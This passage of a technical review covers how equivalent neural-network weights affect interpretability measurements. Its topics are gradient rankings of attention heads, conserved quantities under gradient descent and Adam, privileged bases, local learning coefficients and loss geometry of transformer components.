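A rule for choosing among equivalent weights can remove the ambiguity in the similarities. One such rule is to minimize the sum of all squared weights and biases.

In the running example, suppose the first neuron has input weight w and output weight 2/w. The sum of its squared weights is w² + 4/w², which has a minimum of 4 at w = √2. Splitting the neuron into two copies with all four weights equal to 1 also gives a sum of 4. If the products of the copies' input and output weights are 3 and −1, the sum is at least 2·3 + 2·1 = 8, because the copies partly cancel. An idle neuron increases the sum unless all its weights are zero.

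The two versions with the smallest weight norm have different weights but the same similarities between inputs, measured by the dot product of their hidden activations. For positive inputs x and x′, the single neuron contributes (√2·x)(√2·x′) = 2xx′ to the dot product, and the two copies together contribute xx′ + xx′ = 2xx′.

Theiss and colleagues prove that this holds more generally for ReLU networks, extending a result that Braun and colleagues proved for linear networks. Their result requires that a network of the chosen width can compute the function with neurons only at essential boundaries and no cancellation between neurons at the same boundary. The smallest weights then produce no auxiliary part, and each essential boundary affects the similarities in proportion to the size of its total.

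One ambiguity can remain, because a neuron can be active on either side of its boundary. To rule it out, we write each boundary's input weights and bias as a vector of length 1 and multiply that vector by the boundary's total. If the resulting vectors are linearly independent, all the networks with the smallest weights have the same similarity matrix, whatever their width.

The running example meets this condition, since its two vectors are (2, 0) and (−1, 1). All six XOR solutions also meet it. The tent does not, because its three vectors, (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, −1), add up to zero. Its two mirrored versions have the same minimum cost but different similarities.

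Another rule is to minimize the sum of the squared activations and output weights, but a minimum may not exist. If the test inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(x − 2) is off for all of them. We can then keep scaling up its input weight and bias and scaling down its output weight by the same factor, and its contribution to the sum falls towards zero without reaching it.

### Ranking components by their gradients

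A parameter's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Engineers often treat a large gradient as a sign of importance, for example when they decide which attention heads to prune. But rescaling changes gradients even when it doesn't change the function.

In the running example at x = 2, the derivative of the output is 4 with respect to the first neuron's input weight and 2 with respect to its output weight. Leaving out the bias, we combine these into a score of √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.5. The second neuron's derivatives are −2 and 1, for a score of about 2.2. If we multiply the second neuron's input weight and bias by 5 and divide its output weight by 5, the derivatives become −0.4 and 5. Its score is now about 5.0, which is higher than the first neuron's.

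Kim proves that one can produce any ranking in this way. Suppose a component has two blocks of parameters, and dividing the first by c and multiplying the second by c preserves the function. If the squared lengths of their gradients are a and b, the component's score after rescaling is

S(c) = √(a·c² + b/c²)

The score has a minimum of √(2√(ab)), at c² = √(b/a), and no maximum. To produce a given ranking, we choose target scores in the desired order, all above every component's minimum, and rescale each component to reach its target. We must be able to rescale the components independently, and no gradient can be zero. The theorem covers ordinary attention heads and SwiGLU channels. In grouped-query attention, it applies to whole groups of heads, because the heads in a group share keys and values.

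In DistilBERT, a small language model, Kim used this construction to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads in one layer. The scaling factors were between 0.159 and 4.53. No prediction changed, and no output score moved by more than 0.00001.

He then ran 66 tests on layers of models trained for language classification tasks, using rescaling factors from 0.125 to 10. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling. Privacy-preserving training shrinks an example's gradient if its length exceeds a threshold, and rescaling changed whether this happened for a median of 20.8% of examples.

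These differences can greatly affect a model's accuracy after pruning. In one test, Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from an ELECTRA model that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 95.18% accuracy. Choosing the heads using the original weights reduced accuracy to 50.92%, about as good as guessing, while choosing them using equivalent, rescaled weights left it at 94.84%. The two selections shared 18 heads, so the gap came from the four that differed. None of the 14 tests of this kind had a larger overlap.

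The large factors were deliberate stress tests. Milder factors of 0.5 to 2 still produced accuracy gaps of about 18 percentage points on two tasks, but under one point on another. In eight public models, the factors needed to balance the paired matrices were only between 0.837 and 1.077, so the experiments don't show that gradient rankings are usually misleading for models that haven't been rescaled. The risk is greater for models that have been rescaled for compression, as in some of the quantization methods described earlier.

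### Scores that do not depend on scale

Kim tests or derives several replacements for raw gradients:

- **Whole-head ablation** removes each head's output and measures how much the model's output changes. It needs a separate run of the model for each head.
- **Path normalization** multiplies the length of each block of parameters by the length of its gradient. For the first neuron's input weight in the running example, this gives 1·4 = 4 before rescaling and 4·1 = 4 afterwards.
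- **Canonical balancing** first rescales each pair of blocks to have equal lengths and then computes the gradients.
- **The quotient score** measures the gradient with respect to the product of two matrices, counting only changes that keep the product's rank the same. It is unaffected by any invertible change of basis between the matrices.

The first three methods gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. Path normalization and canonical balancing handle only rescaling, not a general change of basis. The quotient score does handle a general change of basis, but it scores only the product as a whole, not its separate coordinates.

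Canonical balancing always led to the same pruned model, but Kim notes that the model's accuracy could still be poor. These methods also don't remove the ambiguity caused by redundant parts. For example, after the 3/−1 split, path normalization gives the copies' input weights scores of 6 and 2 instead of a single 4.

The table summarizes which measurements survive which rewritings. Reordering is not listed, because it only changes which label each result belongs to.

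| Measurement | Unchanged by | Can change with |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the output with respect to the input | Any rewriting that preserves the function on all inputs | Rewritings that preserve it only on the data |
| Effect of removing a neuron | Rescaling | Splitting, or turning ReLU neurons around |
| Effect of removing a whole head | Any change of basis inside the head | Dividing its work between two heads |
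| Products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V | Any change of basis inside the head | A change of basis in the residual stream |
| Effect of removing one coordinate of a head | Rescaling of coordinates | Mixing of coordinates |
| Parameter length times gradient length | Rescaling | Mixing of coordinates, splitting |
| Raw gradient length | No rewriting listed here | Rescaling, mixing, splitting |
| Dot products between hidden activations | Rotation of the whole activation vector | Rescaling, duplicated or idle neurons |

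Input gradients are the same in two networks that compute the same function, because they depend only on the function near the input. They don't identify which internal part is responsible for the output, so they are of limited use for finding mechanisms.

### The last layer is less free

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* covers readouts with biases as well as the linear readouts discussed earlier. With biases, if two models give the same output scores on every input, their final hidden vectors h and h′ are related by an invertible affine map, h′ = Ah + b.

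The linear case has a short proof. Let h and h* be the two models' hidden vectors, and let Λ and Λ* be their readout matrices, so that Λh = Λ*h* on every input. Both matrices have rank d, the length of the hidden vectors, so there is a matrix L for which LΛ* is the identity. Multiplying both sides of the equation by L gives h* = LΛh, so the same matrix A = LΛ converts h into h* on every input. A is invertible because the vectors h span all d dimensions and Λ has rank d.

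To include biases, we append a 1 to each hidden vector and a column of biases to each readout matrix. The rank and spanning conditions must then hold in d + 1 dimensions. If the models agree only on their softmax probabilities, their readout matrices can also differ by the same vector added to every row, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the probabilities. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also proves an approximate version, in which nearly equal outputs imply nearly aligned hidden vectors. The guarantee is weaker if some direction in the hidden vectors barely affects the scores.

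These conditions rule out the redundancy in the earlier examples. An idle neuron gives the readout matrix a column of zeros, which lowers its rank. Duplicate neurons always have the same activation, so the hidden vectors cannot span all d dimensions. The toy networks also have only one output, while a language model has tens of thousands, usually far more than d.

An affine map can still change the lengths of the hidden vectors and the angles between them, but it preserves what a linear probe can detect. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations and adds a constant. If a probe on one model's final hidden vectors detects toxic text, a probe with suitably converted weights gives exactly the same scores on the other model.

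Probes can sometimes be transferred between real models, even though the models' outputs are not identical. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* describes probes for five properties that were trained on the language model Qwen2.5-7B and transferred to Mistral-7B, using a linear map fitted to both models' activations on the same unlabelled texts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transferred probe for sentiment did best, scoring 0.97. The probe for jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) did worst, falling from 0.97 on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.67 on Mistral-7B.

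The theorem does not extend to middle layers, where an idle neuron can give a probe information that the network never uses. In the running example, both activations are zero at x = −1 and at x = −2, so no probe on them can tell these inputs apart. An idle neuron ReLU(−x), with output weight 0, has activations of 1 and 2 on these inputs, so adding it lets a probe distinguish them without changing the function the network computes.

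## Does training favour some equivalent weights over others?

All points on an orbit have the same loss, so a low loss alone is no reason to expect one over another. Training can still favour some points, because it follows a particular path from particular starting weights, and most training methods involve something that varies along the orbit, such as a penalty on large weights.

### A product of two weights

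The simplest case is the network f(x) = abx, where a and b are single numbers. Its loss L depends only on the product p = ab. Gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = −b·L′(p) and db/dt = −a·L′(p)

It follows that

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2ab·L′(p) + 2ab·L′(p) = 0

The difference a² − b² therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. Suppose the loss is lowest at p = 4. The starting points (1, 1) and (2, ½) compute the same function, but the first leads to (2, 2) and the second to about (2.51, 1.59), both of which compute 4x.

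*Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives similar conserved quantities from other continuous symmetries. A small move along an orbit doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit. For a ReLU neuron, the conserved quantity is the sum of its squared input weights and bias minus the sum of its squared output weights. For neighbouring layers of a linear network, it is the whole matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂, according to Zhao and colleagues. If all the starting weights are tiny, these differences start near zero and stay there, so the layers end up nearly balanced. Permutations give no conserved quantity because they can't be made in small steps. The random starting weights determine which neuron takes which role.

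### Finite steps, noise and weight decay

Real training takes finite steps, and a gradient step of size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²L′(p)². This shrinks the imbalance slightly unless the step is very large. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of data, so L′ usually keeps fluctuating even near the minimum, and the imbalance keeps shrinking. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that the imbalance decays to zero for pairs like this one. For whole layers, SGD balances the gradient noise exactly but the sizes of the weights only approximately. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) explains that with other symmetries, the noise can also make the conserved quantity grow.

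Weight decay of strength ω adds −ωa and −ωb to the two rates, which gives

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2ω(a² − b²)

With weight decay, the imbalance a² − b² decays exponentially. Weight decay alone leaves the ratio a/b unchanged, but combined with the gradient it brings the ratio closer to 1. Starting from (4, 1), a 10% decay gives (3.6, 0.9), still a ratio of 4. The gradient then brings the product back up to 4 without changing a² − b², which gives about (3.65, 1.09) and a ratio of 3.3. Repeating these steps moves the two weights towards equal size. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) analyses training without batch noise, where weight decay is the only restoring force along directions that preserve the predictions. If it is weak, the weights can keep drifting long after the predictions have settled.

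Weight decay can also produce duplicate neurons. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) measures the correlations between neurons in a trained network's second-to-last layer. Training with a weight decay of 0.001 produced blocks of neurons that behaved alike, which were very rare without weight decay. Training can therefore push a network towards weights that have more equivalents.

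### The optimizer matters too

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so small and large gradients produce steps of similar size. In a simplified version that uses only the sign of the current gradient, two positive weights a and b move at the same speed, so a − b stays constant instead of a² − b². From (2, ½), this method reaches about (2.89, 1.39), a different point on the same orbit.

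*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves that no standard optimizer keeps two equivalent transformers equivalent as training continues. Multiplying a query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c makes the query gradient c times smaller. For the two networks to stay equivalent, the query update would need to be c times larger, but gradient descent makes it c times smaller and Adam leaves it about the same. For example, with loss (ab)²/2 and a first Adam step of 0.01, the product ab falls from 1 to 0.980 if the weights (a, b) start at (1, 1), but to 0.899 if they start at (10, 0.1).

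The theorem covers optimizers that use the same learning rate for both models and compute each matrix's update from that matrix's own gradients, apart from weight decay. An optimizer that links the two matrices could avoid the problem.

Kim measured the effect by multiplying one matrix of each chosen pair in layer ℓ by e^(0.2ℓ) and dividing the other by the same factor. This factor reaches about 100 in the last layer of a 24-layer model. The table gives perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) after training. Rebalancing means regularly rescaling the matrices in each pair towards equal size without changing the function the model computes.

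| Parameters | What Kim rescaled | Runs | Not rescaled | Rescaled | Rescaled, with rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 million | Queries and keys, before training | 7 | 22.88 | 23.28 | 22.90 |
| 123.8 million | All pairs, after 10,000 steps | 7 | 20.84 | 24.62 | 20.85 |
| 296.7 million | All pairs, before training | 3 | 25.51 | 111.45 | 25.64 |
| 1.22 billion | All pairs, before training | 1 | 23.81 | 221.24 | 23.70 |

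In the second experiment, the rescaling itself changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001. The damage came from the next 5,000 training steps.

These starting points were deliberately extreme. Rebalancing the 101-million-parameter model made almost no difference when it hadn't been rescaled first, and in a 22-million-parameter model the rescaled runs did slightly better than the others. So the results don't show that good training requires balance.

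Ordinary training doesn't always produce balance either. In the language model Pythia 410M, the query and key matrices started with almost equal norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries), but in some deep layers one norm became up to about 6 times as large as the other. In Pythia 1B, the norms stayed within about 4% of each other. The two-weight example therefore doesn't reliably predict how balanced a particular model trained with Adam will be.

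### Why some residual-stream coordinates stand out

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. These special coordinates might seem surprising, since rotating the residual stream can preserve a transformer's function. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch.

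They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but after a random rotation of the activations it was almost exactly 3. They then tested several explanations:

- Replacing LayerNorm with a normalization that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers.
- Rotating the trained weights barely changed the loss, which counts against the idea that the model needs certain coordinates for numerical precision.
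- They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original. The outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for computation, and not in the residual stream itself.

Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the preference for certain directions to the Adam optimizer. If the starting weights are rotated, plain gradient descent follows the same path, rotated. So if the random starting weights favour no direction, plain gradient descent cannot systematically favour one either. Adam breaks this symmetry because it scales each coordinate separately.

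Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this on a model with 12 million parameters. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result comes from only one small model, but it agrees with the symmetry argument. So a coordinate's large size is weak evidence that it is a unit of the network's mechanism, because an equivalent rotated model has no such coordinate.

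Developers train some current models with Muon as well as Adam. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Muon as an optimizer that scales whole directions of a gradient matrix instead of single entries. Moonshot AI used a variant to pretrain Kimi K2. Rotating the gradient rotates Muon's update in the same way, so the matrices it trains should be less likely to favour particular coordinates. Engineers usually still train embeddings and biases with Adam.

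### Does training prefer degenerate regions?

Singular learning theory predicts a preference of a different kind, between regions of parameter space. It applies to Bayesian learning, which gives every parameter setting a probability instead of choosing one. After n examples, the probability density at θ is proportional to the prior density times e^(−nL(θ)). Combined with the volume law for low-loss settings, this makes the total probability near a minimum with loss L* roughly proportional to

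e^(−nL*) · n^(−λ)

where λ is the LLC and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Of two minima with equal loss, the one with the lower λ gets more probability. The earlier network uv²x, whose correct output is always zero, has λ = 1/4 near (1, 0) and λ = 1/2 near (0, 1). After 10,000 examples, the first region has roughly 10,000^(1/4) = 10 times the probability of the second.

Lower loss can outweigh this advantage. A region whose λ is lower by 10 can make up for an extra average loss of 10·ln(n)/n, which is about 0.009 for 10,000 examples and 0.00014 for a million. With a lot of data, a lower λ therefore matters mainly between regions of almost equal loss.

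It also doesn't favour any point on the orbit of a smooth symmetry, because λ is the same everywhere on the orbit. For the pair with ab = 4, a flat prior spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of the rescaling factor. Favouring balance requires a prior that gives small weights higher probability, the Bayesian counterpart of weight decay.

Gradient descent need not follow these probabilities. Gradient flow never changes a² − b², so from any one starting point it can reach only some of the good solutions. Adding equal random noise in every direction makes gradient descent behave more like Bayesian sampling. But for a rescalable pair, *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* finds that a² − b² diverges with this added noise and decays to zero under SGD, so the Bayesian picture is wrong about SGD in at least this case.

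The theory may still describe the order in which networks learn. In experiments by Urdshals and colleagues, LLC estimates for most of the Pythia models rose steadily during training. This resembles how a Bayesian learner moves to regions with higher λ and lower loss as it gets more data. But training steps are not the same as new examples, and the LLC estimates have the problems described earlier.

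### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, ask which solutions leave a network free to represent its inputs in arbitrary ways. They study linear networks f(x) = W₂W₁x whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. In these networks, every local minimum of the squared error is a global minimum. Braun and colleagues derive exact formulas for all these minima and distinguish four classes of them. In the table, a matrix's size is the sum of its squared entries.

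| What the solution also minimizes | Hidden activations | Lowest error under |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Almost arbitrary | Neither kind of noise in general |
| Size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary | Input noise |
| Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Fixed up to rotation and reflection | Weight noise |
| Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Fixed up to rotation and reflection | Input noise, and also weight noise if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance |

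The training data completely determine the similarities between inputs in the last two classes, but not in the first two. For a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose optimal weights that made the items' hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. In a solution that minimized the hidden activations and W₂, the similarities instead followed the hierarchy.

The network abx shows why the two kinds of noise differ. If we add noise of variance s² to the input, the output error has variance (ab)²s², which is 16s² for both (2, 2) and (4, 1). If we instead add small independent noise of variance s² to each weight, the error variance at x = 1 is about (a² + b²)s², which is 8s² for the first pair and 17s² for the second. The effect of input noise and the accuracy on new data both depend only on the function, so they are the same for networks that agree on every input. Braun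 and colleagues prove that the best solutions for a second dataset also allow arbitrary representations.

They simulated random walks among equivalent weights to see what this means for data analysis. A linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activations soon failed, although the network's function had not changed. How well one network's activations predicted another's depended more on which class the two solutions belonged to than on whether they computed the same function.

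Braun and colleagues also tested ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on images of handwritten digits. They trained the networks from small initial weights, then rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added idle ones. These changes did not affect the networks' sensitivity to input noise but made them more sensitive to weight noise. Duplication had a smaller effect because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

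The analysis describes which solutions are robust, but not how training finds them. For linear networks, the conserved quantities connect the two. Gradient flow from tiny weights keeps the layers nearly balanced and adds almost nothing in input directions absent from the data. It should therefore end close to the class with the smallest weights.

### Networks trained on harder tasks

How much do separately trained networks really vary? Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering bits, comparing two pulses after a delay, producing sine waves and tracking a position. For each condition, they typically trained 50 tanh networks with 128 neurons from different random starting weights, using Adam without weight decay, until the error fell below a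 threshold. They compared the networks in three ways:

- For the dynamics (how the activations change over time), they fitted a linear rule to each network's activity and measured the distance between rules, allowing for rotations and reflections.
- For the weights, they measured the distance between recurrent weight matrices after matching up the neurons as well as possible.
- For behaviour, they measured how much the error varied between networks on longer sequences than those in training.

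Making the tasks harder by adding input and output channels made the networks' dynamics more alike in all four tasks, but their weights differed more. Longer delays or an extra output had the same effect in the pulse task. Behaviour on longer sequences also became more consistent.

Huang and colleagues suggest that harder tasks force a network to move further from its random starting weights, which leaves the final weights more scattered. Their measure of scatter may exaggerate this effect, because it allows for reordering neurons but not for flipping their signs. Sign flips also preserve a tanh network's function, so the measure can count equivalent weights as different. Distances between matrices also tend to grow with the size of their entries.

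In a summary with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) describe two further results. Networks that changed their internal features more during training had more similar dynamics but more varied behaviour on longer sequences, so similar dynamics don't guarantee the same function. Wider networks also had more similar dynamics when the strength of feature learning was held constant. Theiss and colleagues proved that wider networks can represent their inputs in more ways, but training evidently doesn't have to produce that variety. The weights of wider networks also looked more alike, but this is weaker evidence because the distance between them was divided by the number of weights, which tends to make it smaller for wider networks anyway.

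Some of the variation between separately trained networks comes only from the order of their neurons. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) fixed some weights at random values so that no two neurons were interchangeable. They could average the weights of two separately trained networks, without first matching up the neurons, with little or sometimes no increase in test loss. Averaging ordinary networks in the same way increased the loss much more. This suggests that training often finds similar solutions apart from neuron order, though a low loss at the average doesn't prove that both networks use the same mechanism.

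### One neuron, two copies or a cancelling pair

These kinds of selection don't single out one version of the split neuron. A network can compute 2·ReLU(x) with one neuron, with two equal copies, or with copies that contribute 3·ReLU(x) and −ReLU(x). From the earlier calculation, their smallest sums of squared weights are 4, 4 and 8. Weight decay therefore disfavours the cancelling pair, as does small noise in the weights, but neither distinguishes one neuron from two equal copies. Input noise distinguishes none of the three. Gradient flow without weight decay stops at whichever version it reaches, since all three have the lowest loss. So even when training removes the cancelling pair, it can leave two copies that a researcher could describe as two mechanisms or as one.

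## Does the loss geometry around the weights reveal the mechanism?

Some researchers look for evidence about a network's mechanisms in the shape of the loss around its trained weights. If one weight can rise while another falls without changing the output, the two weights probably contribute to the same part of the computation. The pattern of flat, nearly flat and steep directions in the loss might therefore reflect how the network is organized.

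### Same function, different LLC

Equivalent weights can have different LLCs, as the network uv²x showed. This can also happen when a network has a spare neuron. Suppose a tanh network of the form a₁·tanh(w₁x) + a₂·tanh(w₂x) must output 2·tanh(x), which needs only one neuron. The other neuron can be a duplicate, with all four weights equal to 1, or idle, with a₁ = 2, w₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and w₂ = 3. In both cases, the weights can vary along one dimension without changing the output.

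The two settings still have different LLCs. If we raise one duplicate's input weight by s and lower the other's by s, the first-order changes cancel, so the output changes in proportion to s² and the squared error grows like s⁴. With s = 0.1, the output at x = 1 changes by only 0.006. Raising the idle neuron's output weight by 0.1 changes the same output by 0.0995, and the squared error grows with the square of the weight change. If the data contain enough different inputs, the directions contribute as follows.

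| Direction near the duplicates | Contribution to LLC | Direction near the idle neuron | Contribution to LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of output weights | 1/2 | Working neuron's output weight | 1/2 |
| Average of input weights | 1/2 | Working neuron's input weight | 1/2 |
| Difference of input weights | 1/4 | Idle neuron's output weight | 1/2 |
| Division of the output weight | 0 | Idle neuron's input weight | 0 |
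| **Total** | **5/4** | **Total** | **3/2** |

The LLC therefore distinguishes a duplicated neuron from an idle one. But it is also 5/4 for a cancelling pair with output weights 3 and −1. The effects of raising w₁ by s and w₂ by 3s cancel to first order, which again leaves an error proportional to s². So the LLC does not distinguish equal pairs from cancelling pairs, although ablation did earlier.

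### Programs with read errors

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) proposes treating computer programs as singular points in a continuous space. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) works out how a program's structure affects the geometry around it.

The programs Murfet and Troiani study are Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A table of rules gives the symbol to write, the state to enter and the direction to move for each combination of current symbol and state. A second, universal machine runs the program by looking up entries in this table. They replace each entry with a probability distribution over possible entries. An ordinary program is a point where every entry is certain, and moving away from that point makes read errors possible. The universal machine draws a fresh sample whenever it needs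 an entry, so it can read the same entry correctly at one step and wrongly at another.

For a program that answers every input in the data correctly, they study the function

H(w) = average over x of (probability of a wrong answer on x)²

which has the same LLC as the loss of their statistical model. Let w_i be the probability of one particular kind of read error, and let g_i(x) be the number of places where a single error of that kind would make the answer on x wrong. Then, at the program itself,

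½ · ∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = average over x of g_i(x)·g_j(x)

Higher derivatives depend on combinations of several errors.

Murfet and Troiani's main example is a program that accepts a string if it contains the letter A. It has three symbols and two states, which allow 30 kinds of read error. They ran it for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. For 24 of the 30 kinds, a single error could not change any answer. Of the other six, one affected only strings that begin with A, and five affected only strings that begin with B. Because these two groups affected different strings, the mixed second derivatives between them are zero. Three of the five affected only the string BA, so their effects are proportional to one another. This leaves curvature in only four of the 30 directions.

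Two general results connect structure to geometry in the same way:

- If a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each with separate rules, the mixed second derivatives between the two sets of rules are zero.
- If a program can correct any C errors from a chosen set of k kinds, the LLC is at most k/(2(C + 1)) when only those kinds of error can occur. In the example, k = 24 and C = 1, so this LLC is at most 6.

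Inferring structure from geometry is harder. Since g_i is never negative, a zero mixed derivative proves that no input in the data is sensitive to both single errors, but not that the program begins by sorting its inputs.

Murfet and Troiani argue that two programs computing the same function can have different geometries, and that Bayesian learning can therefore favour one of them. They call this view structural Bayesianism. But their only direct comparison of two such programs shows no difference. They take another program for the letter A task, which Clift and colleagues found by automated search, and vary a single table entry in each of the two programs. Along that one direction, both have second derivative 1/3 and LLC 1/2.

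The geometry also depends on the universal machine. Murfet and Troiani describe one that uses a built-in lookup table to skip part of a program's computation, so the structure of that part has no effect on the geometry. They conclude that internal structure belongs to the process of running a program, not to the program's rule table alone. A neural network's architecture fixes how the network uses its weights, which removes the choice of machine. But the theorems about read errors do not cover neural networks, and Murfet and Troiani offer that extension as a hypothesis.

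### The LLC of one attention head

An LLC for a whole network can't be used to tell which part does what. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) restricts it in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only one component's weights and holds the others fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on chosen data, such as computer code. The two restrictions can also be combined.

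They followed the 16 attention heads of a small two-layer language model through training. To have something to compare with, they classified the heads by where they attended and by which predictions suffered when they were ablated:

- Previous-token and current-token heads attend to the token in that position.
- Induction heads continue repeated sequences. After "A B" and a later "A", they help predict "B".
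- Multigram heads help predict common combinations of tokens, including ones with gaps, such as matching brackets.

When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by how their weight-refined LLCs changed over training, the groups matched these types. In the second layer, heads with higher weight-refined LLCs tended to have memorized more token combinations, while induction and bracket-matching heads had lower ones.

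The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a much higher LLC on code. This suggested that the head specialized in patterns common in code. Ablation supported the idea, since removing that head hurt the model's predictions most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

LLC curves also led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed circuit. Partway through training, the first-layer multigram heads seemed to lose information about simple token combinations. To test whether they had begun to support second-layer heads, the researchers disrupted only the signal from these multigram heads to a bracket-matching head in the second layer. This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when they expected the change of role.

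Wang and colleagues could not have grouped the heads confidently from the heads' final LLCs alone. They also had no exact values to check their LLC estimates against, and they trust the order of the estimates more than their size.

Holding the rest of the network fixed can hide redundancy, both when measuring a component's LLC and when ablating it. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is a + b − ab, with a = b = 1. If only one parameter changes, the output stays at 1, so each parameter has a restricted LLC of 0 and ablating either one has no effect. Ablating both lowers the output to 0, and their joint LLC is 1/2.

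### How components respond to a shift in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how the geometry of a component would change if the data changed slightly. Suppose we mix a small share of code into ordinary text. This shifts the probability distribution over nearby weights. The susceptibility of a component C is, up to a constant factor, the rate at which its expected excess loss changes with the share of code. It equals

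χ = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL)

where φ_C is the rise in the ordinary loss when only C's weights vary, and ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on ordinary text. The covariance is over weights sampled near the trained ones using the ordinary loss, so nobody has to retrain the model on the new mixture.

The same calculation works for a single token in its context. Once the component's average is subtracted, a negative value means changes to C that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as C helping to predict the token and a positive value as C suppressing it.

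Baker and colleagues calculated these values for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. Principal component analysis separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. But one pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. Since they had standardized each head's values, the heads in a layer must respond to tokens almost identically, apart from sign and scale. Finer differences between the heads are in the remaining 5% and 1% of the variation.

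The susceptibilities for individual tokens correlated very little with the change in loss after ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that susceptibilities are not redundant. It also means that ablation doesn't independently confirm the susceptibilities of individual tokens.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M. Tokens with similar susceptibilities form recognizable clusters, such as sentence openings, mathematics and code-like syntax, and the model responds to hundreds of such patterns. The clusters show which tokens affect the model's components in similar ways, but not how the components compute their response.

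### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues compared loss geometry with a circuit they had identified separately in Pythia-1B. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings with four types of nested brackets. An exact algorithm would keep a stack, a list of open brackets from which the most recent is removed first. Pythia-1B's top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal too. Among only the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first in 86% of cases.

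To find the circuit, they used ablations and other standard methods, but no geometry. They assigned 26 of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers) to five stages:

1. Encode the tokens.
2. Update the stack.
3. Read the required type of bracket.
4. Convert it into a closing bracket.
5. Shape the final prediction.

As a test, they removed the activation directions that represented the stack from the components that write to it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of directions of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

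They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 training checkpoints. They changed one component's weights at a time and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, which is zero when the two are identical. Unlike earlier LLC samplers at this scale, their method kept the changes small enough to preserve the model's predictions. The second derivatives of this divergence form the Fisher matrix, from which they calculated three measures:

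- The **Fisher trace** adds up the curvature in all directions.
- The **direction count** applies the earlier formula for a quadratic loss, with settings that let even gently curved directions contribute almost 1/2 each.
- The **gain Fisher** is the curvature when the component's whole output is scaled up or down.

The table gives median rank correlations between changes in these measures and changes in ablation effects from one checkpoint to the next. Ji and colleagues adjusted the correlations for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step.

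| Measure | Correlation with the component's own ablation effect | Correlation with the median effect across all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Direction count | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace tracked the component's own effect barely better than it tracked the median effect across the model, so most of the correlation comes from a shared trend. Some of the correlation is specific to the component, since pairing a component with a random other one gave a correlation of only 0.26. When the measurements themselves were compared instead of their changes, the adjusted correlation was just 0.15. A component's Fisher trace also depends heavily on the rest of the network. Changes in the component's own weights accounted for 21% of the changes in its trace, while changes in earlier parts of the network accounted for 35% and changes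 in later parts for 44%.

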